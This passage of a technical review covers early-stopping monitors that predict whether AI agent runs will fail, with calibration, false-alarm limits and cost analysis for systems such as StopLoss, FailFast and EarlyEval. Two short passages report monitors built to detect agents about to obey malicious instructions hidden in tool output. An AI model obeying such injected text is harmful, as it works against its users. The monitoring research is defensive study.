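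where F_t is the prediction at step t, Y is the outcome, the weights w_t add up to 1, and S is a reward that is highest on average for an honest probability. (Hathidara's confidence reward is one such S.) Their main version uses ln F_t if the run succeeds and ln(1 − F_t) if it fails, with more weight on early steps. In a run of three steps the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so predictions of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 score −0.44 if the run succeeds and −1.27 if it fails. Raghu and colleagues prove that the average score is highest only when the prediction at every step equals the true chance of success at that point.

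Platt scaling improved this score by 5.67 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and changed the AUROC by only 0.010. Before scaling, the model's confidence scored 5.66 nats worse than predicting the average success rate for every run. After scaling, it scored only 0.008 nats better, so the scaled confidence contained almost no information about which runs would succeed.

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) introduces Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which summarises the token probabilities of a finished run in 48 features, such as how confidence changes between steps and how uncertain the last step was, and applies logistic regression to them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the method reached an ECE of 0.031, compared with 0.656 for the agent's stated confidence and 0.436 for temperature scaling of the last step's token probabilities. On short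 factual questions, it barely beat temperature scaling on ECE (0.068 against 0.071), though its AUROC was higher (0.752 against 0.698).

The probabilities did not always stay accurate when the task changed. After training on the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, the method ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam as well as a version trained on that exam, with an AUROC of 0.645 against 0.644. But its ECE was 0.504, compared with 0.031 for the other version. The group attributes poor transfer between reasoning tasks to differences in how the agent reasons. A simpler explanation is that success is much rarer on the harder exam, which would make nearly every probability too high. Moving from one set of factual questions to a similar one did not make the results worse.

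### Why good probabilities don't cap false alarms

A threshold's false-alarm rate, the share of successful runs it stops, depends on how the scores are spread over those runs, and calibrating the probabilities does not control that spread. Suppose a perfectly calibrated estimator gives 50 runs a score of 0.8 and another 50 a score of 0.2. Then 40 runs in the first group and 10 in the second succeed, so a threshold of 0.3 stops 10 of 50 successes, a false-alarm rate of 20%. If an equally well-calibrated estimator gives 90 runs the high score and 10 the low one, the same threshold stops only 2 of 74 successes, or 2.7%.

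In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) recalibrated agents' predicted chances of success with isotonic regression, which can fit any rising curve. They stopped a run when its recalibrated chance fell below the target false-alarm rate. In tests on agents that answer questions and solve mathematics problems, the actual false-alarm rate still exceeded the target.

Repeated checks can stop even more runs that would have succeeded. Two checks that each pass 98% of these runs may together pass only 96%. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates the effect when each check independently stops 5% of the would-be successes that reach it. Five checks then stop 22.6% of all would-be successes, ten stop 40.1% and twenty stop 64.2%. Real checks are not independent, so the figure for ten checks could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

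### Calibrating on each success's worst score

Liang and colleagues set the threshold without needing to know the overlap. A run stops if its predicted chance of failure crosses the threshold at any check, so only the highest prediction matters for each successful run. They record this maximum for each past successful run and sort the maxima. With n runs and a target false-alarm rate of ρ, the threshold can stop at most ρn of them, rounded down. They had 90 successful runs and a target of 5%, which allows four false alarms, so they set the threshold just above the fifth-highest maximum, at 0.876.

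The method needs no failed runs, and the scores don't have to be probabilities. It also works for any number of checks per run, provided that future runs get about as many as the earlier runs did.

A trigger that stopped four of 90 past successes could still stop more than 5% of future ones, because the past rate may have been low by chance. Liang and colleagues call their target an empirical constraint, not a guarantee. They also note that they had already used the same tasks to choose between versions of the estimator.

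### How many successes a promise requires

The least data a promise needs can be worked out from the best possible result, in which a trigger stops none of n past successes. If the trigger's true success retention were r, the chance of this result would be rⁿ. To rule out a retention below r with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(r).

This gives 29 successes for a retention of 90%, 59 for 95%, 149 for 98%, and 299 for 99%. The formula doesn't include the quality of the estimator, because the test depends only on which runs survive. Even a trigger that never fires needs 299 successes to pass the test for 99%. If the trigger stops one success in the sample, certifying 95% takes 93 successes instead of 59. An agent that succeeds in a fifth of its runs needs about 300 runs to produce 59 successes and about 1,500 to produce 299.

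Sadhuka and colleagues turn this into a rule for setting the threshold. Like Liang and colleagues, they sort the worst scores from each past success, but they choose a position in the list that allows fewer false alarms, so that the false-alarm rate stays within the target with a chosen level of confidence. When there are too few successes, the rule sets an infinite threshold, so the trigger never fires. Gao uses an equivalent rule. For a 5% target at 95% confidence, it allows one alarm among 100 past successes and 11 among 372. It would allow none among Liang and colleagues' 90 successes. They allowed four, which supports only the weaker claim that the false-alarm rate is below about 10%.

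These calculations assume that the successes are independent, but repeated attempts at one task are not independent. If an easy bug accounts for ten of the 59 successes, the sample is weaker evidence about other bugs than 59 independent successes would be. Gao therefore counts tasks instead of runs. One of his monitors predicted whether a web agent would fail in a customer-management program, with an AUROC of 0.874. But he had only 23 independent kinds of task with successful runs for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% false-alarm target, so the rule set no threshold.

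A cap on false alarms also doesn't guarantee that the trigger will catch any particular share of failures. In another of Gao's tests, a monitor was used to detect when agents were about to obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms it caught none of 38 cases, because a few safe attempts had such high scores that the threshold was set above the scores of all 38.

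Better scores can recover some of this loss. Sadhuka and colleagues replace the latest score with a ratio that uses all the scores so far,

M_t = (1 − g_t) / g_t × π / (1 − π),

where g_t is a classifier's predicted chance of success and π is the agent's overall success rate. If g_t is 0.2 and π is 0.6, the ratio is 6, meaning that this sequence of scores is six times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one. On questions that require several documents, with a very loose false-alarm target of 40%, thresholding the ratio caught 78% of failures. The same rule applied to the raw scores caught 36%.

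If the ratio were exact, the threshold could be set without calibration runs, because Ville's inequality guarantees that at most 5% of successful runs would ever reach a ratio of 20. But the ratio is only an estimate, and a variant of this shortcut exceeded its target error rate on two of the three datasets that Sadhuka and colleagues discuss. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) found a similar violation on mathematics problems with one model, at targets of 5% and 10%. It also found that a single threshold on the raw score detected wrong answers earlier than the ratio did, so the ratio's advantage seems to depend on the scores used to compute it.

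### A separate gate for every round

A single threshold treats a score of 0.876 the same at step 5 and step 20, even though the estimator may be much more reliable at step 20. Ruan and colleagues instead use the hidden-state probes described earlier to set a separate threshold, or gate, for each of the first six rounds. They call this series of gates a recall-controlled cascade. The user chooses the share of successes to retain, such as 95%, and the method divides the permitted losses among the rounds.

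It first splits the tasks into three parts, with 20% for setting thresholds, 20% for comparing designs and 60% for the final test. All attempts at a task stay in the same part.

Each gate then gets an allowance, the minimum share of successful runs still going at that round that it must let through. For each possible threshold, the method counts how many successful runs would pass and computes a Clopper–Pearson lower bound, the lowest true pass rate consistent with that count at 95% confidence. If 98 of 100 successful runs pass, the bound is about 93.8%, which meets an allowance of 90% but not 95%. The method picks the threshold that stops the most runs while keeping the bound at or above the allowance. If there are too few successful runs for the bound to reach the allowance, the gate stops nothing.

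The method chooses the allowances by search. Each of the six gates can have one of six values from 85% to 100%, where 100% turns the gate off, so there are 46,656 combinations. The method simulates every combination on the second part of the tasks and records the tokens saved and the share of successes that survive all six gates. This measures the overlap between gates directly.

With so many combinations, the one that looks best probably does so partly by chance. The method therefore considers only combinations whose simulated retention is at least 2 percentage points above the target, and picks the one that saves the most tokens. If none qualifies, it stops no runs. Ruan and colleagues tested this margin with one model over 20 random splits of the data. At a 95% target, retention fell below the target in ten splits without the margin and in one split with it. The margin reduced token savings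 by about ten percentage points.

A margin makes a shortfall less likely but doesn't rule it out. To get a guarantee, the developer freezes the chosen cascade, runs it on fresh data, and computes one more Clopper–Pearson bound on the share of successful runs that pass every gate. This bound holds however large the search was, because the developer fixed the cascade before seeing the new runs. The sample sizes derived above apply here, so with the 114 or so successes in a typical part of Ruan and colleagues' data, the developer could certify a retention of at most 97.4%.

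The table shows the share of generated tokens saved with the margin but without the certificate. The baseline is a single gate, placed at the round that worked best in the same search.

| Environment and model | One gate, 90% retention | Cascade, 90% retention | One gate, 95% retention | Cascade, 95% retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 25.8% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 10.7% | 17.2% |
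| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 14.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 8.0% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 1.1% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 3.8% | 41.5% |

The cascade saved more in every case. Its relative advantage was greatest with Llama on WebShop, where the probe was close to chance for two rounds and the search could leave the early gates loose. When the allowed losses were divided evenly among the gates, the cascade saved at most 8.3% at 90% retention and nothing at 95%.

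Average retention in the final test was always within 2.4 percentage points of the target. Savings varied much more from split to split, with standard deviations of 12.5 points for the 45.0% saving and 15.8 points for the 41.5% saving. A team that builds one cascade from one set of runs may therefore save far more or far less than the table shows.

Gao's point about repeated attempts also applies here. The data used to set thresholds contains 160 runs for each benchmark, but these cover only 20 different tasks in TextCraft, with eight runs each, and 40 in WebShop, with four runs each. The Clopper–Pearson bounds treat every successful run as independent, so they are probably too optimistic about new tasks.

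As a stress test, Ruan and colleagues applied the method to 477 runs from each of two models on the household tasks of ALFWorld. Qwen-2.5-7B succeeded in 250 of its runs. At a 95% target, the cascade saved 10.7% of tokens, compared with 3.3% for a single gate, and kept 94.3% of successes. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106 runs. With so few successes to learn from, most gates stayed open, and the cascade saved 2.4% of tokens while keeping 97.4% of successes. When data are scarce, the method mostly saves fewer tokens rather than losing more successes.

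### When new runs differ from the old ones

All of these methods assume that future runs resemble the ones used for calibration. Formally, the runs must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old and new runs together would not change the probability of any result. For example, 99 past successful runs and one new successful run can be ranked by the worst score each received. If the runs are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five worst. A trigger that fires only on scores worse than the fifth-worst of the 99 will therefore stop a new run that would have succeeded at most 5% of the time.

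That 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn, so the rate for a particular set can be higher. Ruan and colleagues compared a gate set this way with a Clopper–Pearson gate at a 95% target. The first gate kept only 93.3% and 94.0% of successes for two of the three models, while the Clopper–Pearson gate kept at least 96.6% for all three. The Clopper–Pearson guarantee is stronger because it holds with 95% confidence for the calibration set actually drawn, but Gao notes that it also requires independent runs.

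Neither guarantee holds when the tasks change. Liang and colleagues used 90 successful runs from SWE-rebench to set a threshold with a target of 5% false alarms, then applied it unchanged to two other benchmarks with the agent model GPT-5.6 Luna. The trigger stopped 1.0% of successful runs on SWE-bench Verified but 27.8% (40 of 144) on SWE-bench Pro. This difference did not show up in the AUROC, which was 0.622 on Verified and 0.614 on Pro when compared at similar levels of spending.

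Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs and a shift in the scores caused the higher false-alarm rate on Pro. The median successful run took 16 steps on Pro and 13 on Verified, so it had four checks instead of three. Across all runs, the average was about 5.9 checks on Pro and 4.6 on Verified. If every check carried the same risk, the extra checks would raise a false-alarm rate of 1.0% to only about 1.3%. Some very long runs could add more, but most of the increase must come from the shift in scores.

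A shift in scores can cause more false alarms without changing the AUROC. If the estimator rated every run on Pro as 0.1 more likely to fail, the ranking would stay the same, but every success with a worst score between 0.776 and 0.876 would cross the threshold. Harmless behavior can raise a score. In one false alarm on Verified, the agent repeatedly tried to recover a stuck terminal, which the estimator scored at 0.955, but the agent went on to fix the bug.

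Calibrating on a mixture of tasks only partly solves this. Liang and colleagues set the threshold for Claude Sonnet 4.6 using the model's own successful runs, about two-thirds from Verified and one-third from Pro. On new tasks, the trigger stopped none of the 326 runs that would have succeeded on Verified and nine of the 107 on Pro. The combined false-alarm rate was 2.1%, well within the target, but the rate on Pro alone was 8.4%.

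Salem and colleagues found the same weakness in language models that decline to answer some questions. They set one threshold to limit the error rate among the answers given. After a moderate change in the mix of question types, at least one type exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. With separate thresholds for types and difficulty levels, this no longer happened for two models on one benchmark, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. Each group also needs enough calibration data, which for agents could mean 59 successes for every kind of task.

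A certificate doesn't protect against such changes either. Gao also tested a second monitor for malicious instructions, which read the agent's hidden state only at the last token of its input. Its threshold was properly certified on 100 independent cases to keep false alarms below 10%, but the rate on new cases was 18.7%. If the old and new cases had come from the same distribution, a result that bad would have had a probability of about 0.2%.

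### When to recalibrate

A new agent model, a different prompt, another kind of task or a longer step limit can change the scores or the number of checks, so each is a reason to recalibrate. Salem and colleagues restored their guarantee after a prompt change by recalibrating on new data. But a new threshold can't fix an estimator that ranks runs badly. On Verified at step 8, Liang and colleagues' estimator had an AUROC of 0.627 on the GPT runs it was designed for and 0.578 on Claude's. With a threshold set for Claude, it stopped no runs on Verified, even those that failed. Ruan and colleagues recommend refreshing the probes as well as the thresholds when conditions change.

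The share of runs that the trigger stops can give an early warning, because it can be measured before the outcomes are known. With Liang and colleagues' threshold, it was about 2% on Verified and 33% on Pro. A jump like that could mean that the agent is failing more often, but here the failure rate rose only from 28% to 32%.

A live trigger also biases the data used to recalibrate it. Runs that it stops but that would have succeeded are never recorded as successes, so every recorded success has a worst score on the safe side of the threshold. If a team recalibrates on these runs with a 5% target, the new threshold stops 5% of the successes that the old one kept. After four such updates, the share of successes kept would fall from 95% to about 77%, even if the agent and tasks stayed the same. Raghu and colleagues face the same problem when scoring probabilities. Their method can handle runs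 cut off by a fixed step limit, but not runs that a monitor stopped because they looked likely to fail.

One solution is to let a random sample of runs continue after an alarm and record how they end. If 10% of runs are exempt from stopping and the agent succeeds in 60% of those runs, collecting 59 successes takes about 1,000 runs in total.

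## What does a false alarm cost, and when does stopping pay?

A team can hold false alarms to 5% and still lose money if monitoring and lost successes cost more than stopping runs early saves. Liang and colleagues give the most detailed accounts of this for coding agents. They named their monitor StopLoss after the stop-loss order in finance, which sells a share once its price falls to a set level.

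### How StopLoss works

At each check, StopLoss reads the number of steps so far and the last three steps, each with the agent's action and the computer's response. Software shortens this text to fit in 1,600 tokens. StopLoss doesn't receive the bug report, but three steps of work on a hard bug may still show that it is hard.

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 61,315 three-step windows from 4,867 tasks, using runs by two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. The training answer is ABORT for every window from a failed run. In a successful run, it is DELIVER for windows at the last two steps and CONTINUE for earlier ones.

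The monitor doesn't write out an answer. It processes the window once, which produces a number z for each possible next token, and the score compares the numbers for the first tokens of the three answers:

s = e^(z_ABORT) / (e^(z_ABORT) + e^(z_CONTINUE) + e^(z_DELIVER)).

If the three numbers are 2, 1 and 0, the score is 0.67. The main version averages the scores of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each trained with a different random seed. Running all five takes about one second of GPU time per check, which costs $0.00024.

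Liang and colleagues tested StopLoss on runs by GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent made one attempt at each of 425 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 213 from SWE-bench Pro. Six large models served as rival judges and read the same windows as StopLoss. GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna judged Luna's runs, while Claude Opus 5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 judged Sonnet's. A judge could write up to three sentences of reasoning before giving a probability of failure. Liang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each judge, using the same past successes and the same 5% target as for StopLoss. One check by a judge cost between 8 and 326 times as much as one by StopLoss.

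### The break-even condition

The study's main measure is the cost per retained solve, which is everything spent on the agent and the monitor, divided by the number of successes that the trigger lets through. Suppose that without a trigger the agent spends C on all its runs and S of them succeed, so that each success costs C/S. The trigger avoids a share g of that spending, monitoring adds a share m, and the false-alarm rate is r. The bill is then C(1 − g + m) and the number of successes is S(1 − r), so the cost per success changes by the factor

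(1 − g + m) / (1 − r).

This is below 1 only if g > m + r. For example, if a trigger avoids 10% of the spending and monitoring adds 2%, it must lose less than 8% of the successes to lower the cost per success.

Claude Opus 5 ranked failures better than any other monitor in the study and still lost money. On Sonnet's Verified runs, its AUROC was 0.747 when Liang and colleagues compared moments at which similar amounts had been spent. StopLoss scored 0.561. Opus 5 stopped 32% of the failures and 4.3% of the successes, which avoided 16.0% of the spending. But its checks cost $127, or 44.9% of what the runs themselves cost. The factor is

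(1 − 0.160 + 0.449) / (1 − 0.043) = 1.347,

so each success cost 34.7% more than with no trigger at all. If the checks had been free, each success would have cost about 12% less. All the judges ran at high reasoning effort and checked every three steps, so a team could probably make them cheaper by asking for less reasoning or checking less often.

The same formula suggests that FailFast would reduce the computation needed per success. Wang and colleagues estimate that it adds 0.1% to 0.6% to the agent's computation. If its actual false-alarm rate matched the 5% target, its 15.7% token saving on the 9-billion-parameter agent would mean about 11% fewer tokens per success.

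### Savings from nothing to a third

The table shows the results for the main version of StopLoss. A negative change means that each success became cheaper.

| Benchmark and agent | Change in cost per retained solve | Successes kept | Failures stopped | Change with the three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, Luna | −4.5% | 99.0% | 5.0% | +8.4% to +116.8% |
| Verified, Sonnet | +0.2% | 100% | 0% | +10.3% to +34.7% |
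| Pro, Luna | −24.2% | 72.2% | 43.5% | 0.0% to +59.3% |
| Pro, Sonnet | −30.6% | 91.6% | 19.8% | −29.0% to −17.2% |

StopLoss had a lower cost per success than every judge in all four settings. On Luna's runs, this was mostly because its checks cost less, since the judges ranked failures about as well. Luna's 425 Verified runs cost $28.44 in total, while checking them cost $33.20 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.44 with StopLoss. Sonnet's runs on Pro were expensive enough that even the judges saved more than they cost. A version of StopLoss built on Qwen3-8B saved 48.1% there but kept only 83.2% of the successes.

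With Sonnet on Verified, StopLoss stopped no runs, so it only added its own small cost. The 4.5% saving with Luna depends on very few runs. Across all of Luna's Verified runs, three of the eight correctly stopped failures accounted for 66% of the savings from these stops. In one typical case, StopLoss stopped the agent at step 17, while it was still investigating nested sums in the algebra library SymPy, and avoided $0.225 of the run's $0.306 cost. The Pro tasks come from only three software projects, so the larger savings there may not hold for other projects. With one attempt per task, the results can't distinguish detecting a failing run from detecting a hard task, though stopping saves money in either case.

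The accounting leaves out some costs and overstates others. Liang and colleagues charge full price for re-read text, without the usual discount. Applying the discount would reduce the savings more than it would reduce the cost of monitoring. With Luna on Verified, the saving disappears if monitoring becomes 3.8 times as expensive, but on Pro some saving remains even at ten times the cost.

The figures also exclude the cost of building the monitor. StopLoss was trained on about 5,000 finished runs. If each cost 6.7 cents, as Luna's runs on Verified did, the total would be about $340. The trigger saves about a third of a cent per run with Luna on Verified, so recovering that cost would take more than 90,000 runs. With Sonnet on Pro, it would take about 500. A team that already keeps records of its agents' runs avoids most of this cost.

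### What is a lost success worth?

On Pro with Luna, StopLoss lowers the cost per success by 24.2% but stops 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded. Based on the published figures, the 213 complete runs cost about $23.50, and StopLoss saves about $10.60 of that after monitoring costs, or 27 cents for each success lost.

This is a good bargain for someone who has an endless supply of similar tasks and doesn't mind which ones get solved. A company that collects solved bugs as training data is roughly in that position. For the original $23.50, it could start about 390 tasks with StopLoss and get 190 successes instead of 144.

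Stopping early is a bad trade if there are only 213 bugs and someone is waiting for each fix. With stopping, the agent delivers 104 fixes instead of 144. If a fix is worth $20, the team gives up $800 worth of fixes to save $10.60.

In general, when the number of tasks is fixed and failures do no harm, a trigger is worth using only if a success is worth less than

(C/S) × (g − m) / r,

which is the money saved divided by the number of successes lost. The condition g > m + r is the special case in which a success is worth exactly C/S, the average cost of producing one. Cost per retained solve therefore values a lost bug fix at the few cents that the agent spends on a typical fix. But people usually run agents because the result is worth far more than the tokens.

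By this measure, even the cautious setting on Verified looks poor. StopLoss kept 99% of Luna's successes there, but it saved only about $1.55 and lost three fixes, which is 52 cents saved per lost fix. A team that values a fix at one dollar would do better to let those runs finish. The best case is Sonnet on Pro, where the trigger saved $130 to $180 and lost nine fixes, or $15 to $20 saved per lost fix. Sonnet's tokens cost 12.5 to 15 times as much as Luna's, so stopping a run saves more money.

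Whether stopping pays also depends on how much harm failed runs do. On Pro with Luna, StopLoss also stopped 30 runs that would have failed. If a good fix is worth $20, the trigger pays off when each bad fix would have cost the team more than about $26, for example in reviewing time or a broken release.

Choosing a monitor by cost per retained solve can also lead to the wrong choice. With Sonnet on Pro, StopLoss cut that cost by 30.6% and Claude Opus 5 cut it by 26.5%. But Opus 5 kept 102 successes and stopped 33 failures, while StopLoss kept 98 and stopped 21. Each of Opus 5's four extra successes cost roughly $6 to $8, which is cheap if a developer would otherwise have to write the fix.

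A team can price a lost success at what the next-best source would charge for it. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), a framework for comparing language models by the expected cost of a correct answer, assumes that a human expert is available as well as the model. It estimates the expert's price from typical pay and the time a problem takes. A team could likewise price each false alarm from its own developers' pay and the time they would need for the task, and report the number of lost successes next to any saving.

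### A wrong entry in a benchmark

When a developer runs an agent only to measure how good it is, the developer needs to know whether the run would have passed. Because nobody is waiting for the fix, a false alarm only adds one wrong result. Shi and colleagues designed EarlyEval for this use. They report that one pass over SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935 for three recent models, and teams may repeat such a pass dozens of times while they adjust an agent.

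EarlyEval has two sets of decision trees, one that predicts success and one that predicts failure. It stops a run as soon as either prediction reaches a threshold, then records the predicted outcome as the result. Stopping a likely success makes sense here because the edit won't be used afterward. In one run on a bug in a Python library, the agent made its only change to the source code at step 23, then kept testing until step 45. An observer who knew the correct fix could have recorded a pass at step 23.

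When Shi and colleagues set the threshold to 0.95 on SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped 35% of runs, was right in 95% of those cases, and saved 26% of all steps. Across three benchmarks, it saved 13% to 26% of steps with an accuracy of 89% to 97%, and agents' scores shifted by one or two percentage points on average.

The scores move so little partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. On the 500 Verified tasks, EarlyEval recorded about six failures as successes and two successes as failures for the average agent, which raised the agent's score by about 0.8 points. At a looser threshold of 0.75, EarlyEval saved 63% of steps and got about 9% of results wrong, but scores shifted by only 4.1 points on average.

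The errors can cancel only if both kinds occur. On the other two benchmarks, which cover command-line work and tool use, the predictions of success were too unreliable or too rare to be useful, so Shi and colleagues ranked agents with the failure predictor alone. Using only that predictor can only lower a score. Strong agents have more successes to lose, and the top three did lose more than the average agent. In one test on the command-line tasks, agents lost 2.0 points on average, but OpenHands with Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.6.

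The ranking of agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation between 0.959 and 0.994. This is enough to tell a clearly better agent from a worse one, but a shift of one or two points could hide the effect of a small prompt change. Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for comparisons during development and complete runs for published scores.

### A wrong reward in training

Reinforcement learning needs even more runs than benchmarking. *Divergent Paths* uses a method called GRPO, in which the model attempts each task 16 times and training reinforces the attempts that did better than the group's average. Precog-RM monitors these attempts. When it stops one, the predicted outcome becomes the reward, so a false alarm leaves the run in the training data with the wrong reward.

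Suppose 4 of 16 attempts would succeed. The average reward is 0.25, and each success is 0.75 above it. If Precog-RM wrongly stops one of the four and counts it as a failure, the average falls to about 0.19 and that attempt is now 0.19 below it. Training will then discourage the steps that were leading to a success. Dropping the attempt from training would do less damage, because the model would learn nothing from it.

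*Divergent Paths* trained Qwen3-8B on simulated retail customer service for 50 batches of 20 tasks, with three random seeds per setting. The model passed 20.8% of the test tasks before training.

| Training setting | Computation saved | Test tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | none | 35.0% |
| Threshold 0.8, four attempts per group always finish | 10.1% | 35.6% |
| Threshold 0.8, with example runs collected in advance | 47.3% | 31.9% |
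| Threshold 0.7, with example runs collected in advance | 63.0% | 28.3% |

The most cautious setting saved a tenth of the computation with no visible loss in performance. Saving 47.3% lowered performance by 3.1 percentage points, so the model still made 78% of the gain it would otherwise have made from training. The paper calls this performance comparable because the gap is smaller than the standard deviation across seeds (3.6 points). But three seeds are too few to rule out a real loss, and the results fall further at the looser threshold.

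The 47.3% saving also leaves out the computation for the example runs. A larger model produced 16 of these per task in advance so that Precog-RM could start predicting from the first batch. That is about 1,200 runs for the 74 training tasks, compared with 16,000 during training itself. When Precog-RM learned only from runs in the current training, the largest saving was 43.0%, and the model passed 30.8% of the test tasks.

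These comparisons give every setting the same number of batches. A team with a fixed amount of computation could instead use what early stopping saves to run more batches. A team could also halve its computation without early stopping, by training normally for half as long. Comparing the settings at equal computation would show more directly whether early stopping is worthwhile.

### When tokens get cheaper

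The money a trigger can save depends on the price of tokens, which is falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In one of their examples, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the two agents in the StopLoss study, matched the score of OpenAI's o3 on a science exam less than 18 months later, at $0.0004 per question instead of $0.30.

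Their benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, so the rate may be different for coding agents. The rate varies a lot even within mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a 24.5-fold yearly fall in the cost of a correct answer on one set of problems and a 3.2-fold yearly fall on another.

If the agent and the monitor become cheaper at the same rate, g, m, r and the percentage saved per success don't change. But the dollar savings shrink, while a working bug fix is worth as much as before. With Luna on Verified, StopLoss saved 52 cents for each fix it lost. If prices fell 13-fold, it would save 4 cents per lost fix. If only the agent became cheaper, the trigger would stop paying for itself once the agent's price had fallen 3.8-fold, which would take about six months at that rate.

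Companies' total bills have still risen because they use agents more. Landymore (2026) reports in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* that Uber limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month. Under a limit like this, an employee can use tokens saved on one task for another, so stopping a run that would fail may be worth more than the price of the tokens it saves.

Cheaper tokens hardly affect a trigger meant to prevent harm. For the agent that buys non-refundable tickets, a 13-fold fall in the cost of finishing lowers the threshold only from 90.5% to 90.0%. In the earlier example of a bug fix whose failure does no harm, the same fall lowers the threshold from 5% to 0.4%, so almost every run should continue.

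## Do learned triggers beat a fixed step budget?

The savings reported so far are relative to letting every run finish. A team could also save tokens by lowering the agent's step limit, which needs no training and adds no overhead. A learned trigger is worth building only if it does better than a lower step limit.

A step budget is itself a trigger. Its score is the number of steps taken so far, and it raises an alarm on any run that is still going after step B. If N is the length a run would reach without the budget, then

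false-alarm rate = Pr(N > B | success)

failure capture = Pr(N > B | failure).

Suppose 5% of successful runs and 30% of failed runs go past step 60. A 60-step budget then has a 5% false-alarm rate and catches 30% of failures. It can be compared directly with any estimator whose threshold gives the same false-alarm rate.

### Why counting steps works, and where it goes wrong

A step budget catches failures because failed runs tend to be longer. Even stopping late can save many tokens, because the agent rereads all the earlier text at every step. If every step adds the same amount of text, an agent that stops at step 60 of 100 has read only 36% of the tokens it would have read in the full run.

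*SWE-smith* (2025) trained a coding model with 32 billion parameters and found that most of the model's failed runs ended at the turn or cost limit, so the average cost of a task depended strongly on the limit. If failing agents usually continue until something stops them, a trigger will likewise seem to save more when the limit is 250 steps than when it is 100.

A fixed step budget can't catch short failures. An agent that submits a wrong fix at step 15 may have used as many steps as one that solved an easy bug, and any limit low enough to stop it would also stop most successes.

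The opposite error is to stop slow runs that would have succeeded. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) ran the model Kimi K3 on five SWE-bench Verified tasks with differently worded instructions. An initial limit of 60 turns cut off 112 runs, and 108 of them succeeded when rerun with a limit of 120. The agent nearly always solves these five tasks, so almost any early stop would have cut off a success. But the 60-turn limit also stopped runs with sparse instructions more often, because they took more turns.

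Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, tested time limits from 0 to 120 minutes on a small coding model, with a larger model taking over whenever the small one failed or ran out of time. Very short limits cut off tasks the small model would have solved. The longest limit saved the most, 16.4% of GPU-hours compared with using the large model for everything. Choosing the model for each task by human difficulty labels saved 17.9%. Every run in the experiment was already limited to 120 minutes, so the best timeout stopped nothing early, although the group presents the result as a success for a simple timeout. The simulation also used the benchmark's tests to decide whether the small model had failed, which a team fixing a new bug usually can't do.

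### The comparison at equal false-alarm rates

Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They tested FailFast, their text-reading monitor, and AgentStop, which they adapted to check at every step, against a control that uses only the step count. They set the thresholds for all three in the same way and for the same false-alarm targets. Each cell below gives the share of failures caught, then the share of all tokens saved.

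| Agent's model | Target false-alarm rate | FailFast | AgentStop, every step | Step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5% | 30.5%, 20.4% | 21.0%, 12.5% | 19.8%, 11.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25% | 68.3%, 49.0% | 54.5%, 37.2% | 50.9%, 33.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5% | 34.7%, 15.7% | 35.1%, 10.2% | 34.7%, 10.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25% | 72.2%, 50.1% | 62.9%, 43.8% | 57.1%, 38.3% |
| Gemma4-31B | 5% | 27.2%, 14.6% | 23.8%, 10.3% | 20.8%, 10.0% |
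| Gemma4-31B | 25% | 57.4%, 32.3% | 51.5%, 27.5% | 51.5%, 27.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5% | 22.7%, 16.0% | not possible | 17.8%, 12.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 44.8%, 37.1% | not possible | 32.5%, 30.2% |

FailFast saved more tokens than the step count in every row. On Qwen3.6-27B at the 5% setting, each stopped 16 of the 333 runs that would have succeeded, but FailFast stopped 51 runs that would have failed and the step count stopped 33. By the break-even formula in the previous section, the step count lowers the cost per success by about 7% and FailFast by about 16%.

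On Qwen3.5-9B at the same setting, the two each caught 90 failures and stopped 12 runs that would have succeeded. FailFast saved more tokens (15.7% against 10.9%) because it raised its alarms earlier. If text grows as before, stopping a 100-step run at step 30 avoids 91% of the reading, and stopping it at step 60 avoids 64%. FailFast had trained only on runs by Qwen3.6-27B. A version trained on runs by Qwen3.5-9B caught 39.8% of failures.

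The step count is still a strong baseline. At the 5% setting, it achieved 56% to 75% of FailFast's savings, depending on the agent. AgentStop barely improved on the step count at that setting, and saved slightly less than it on Qwen3.5-9B. On Gemma at the 20% and 25% settings, AgentStop's results match the step count's to the last decimal, so its token probabilities may have added nothing there.

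The step count caught the largest share of failures on Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest of the four agents. This fits *SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark of long-term code maintenance, where weaker models tended to use all 20 turns without meeting the requirements while stronger ones finished early. If better agents spend less time stuck, a step budget will catch fewer of their failures.

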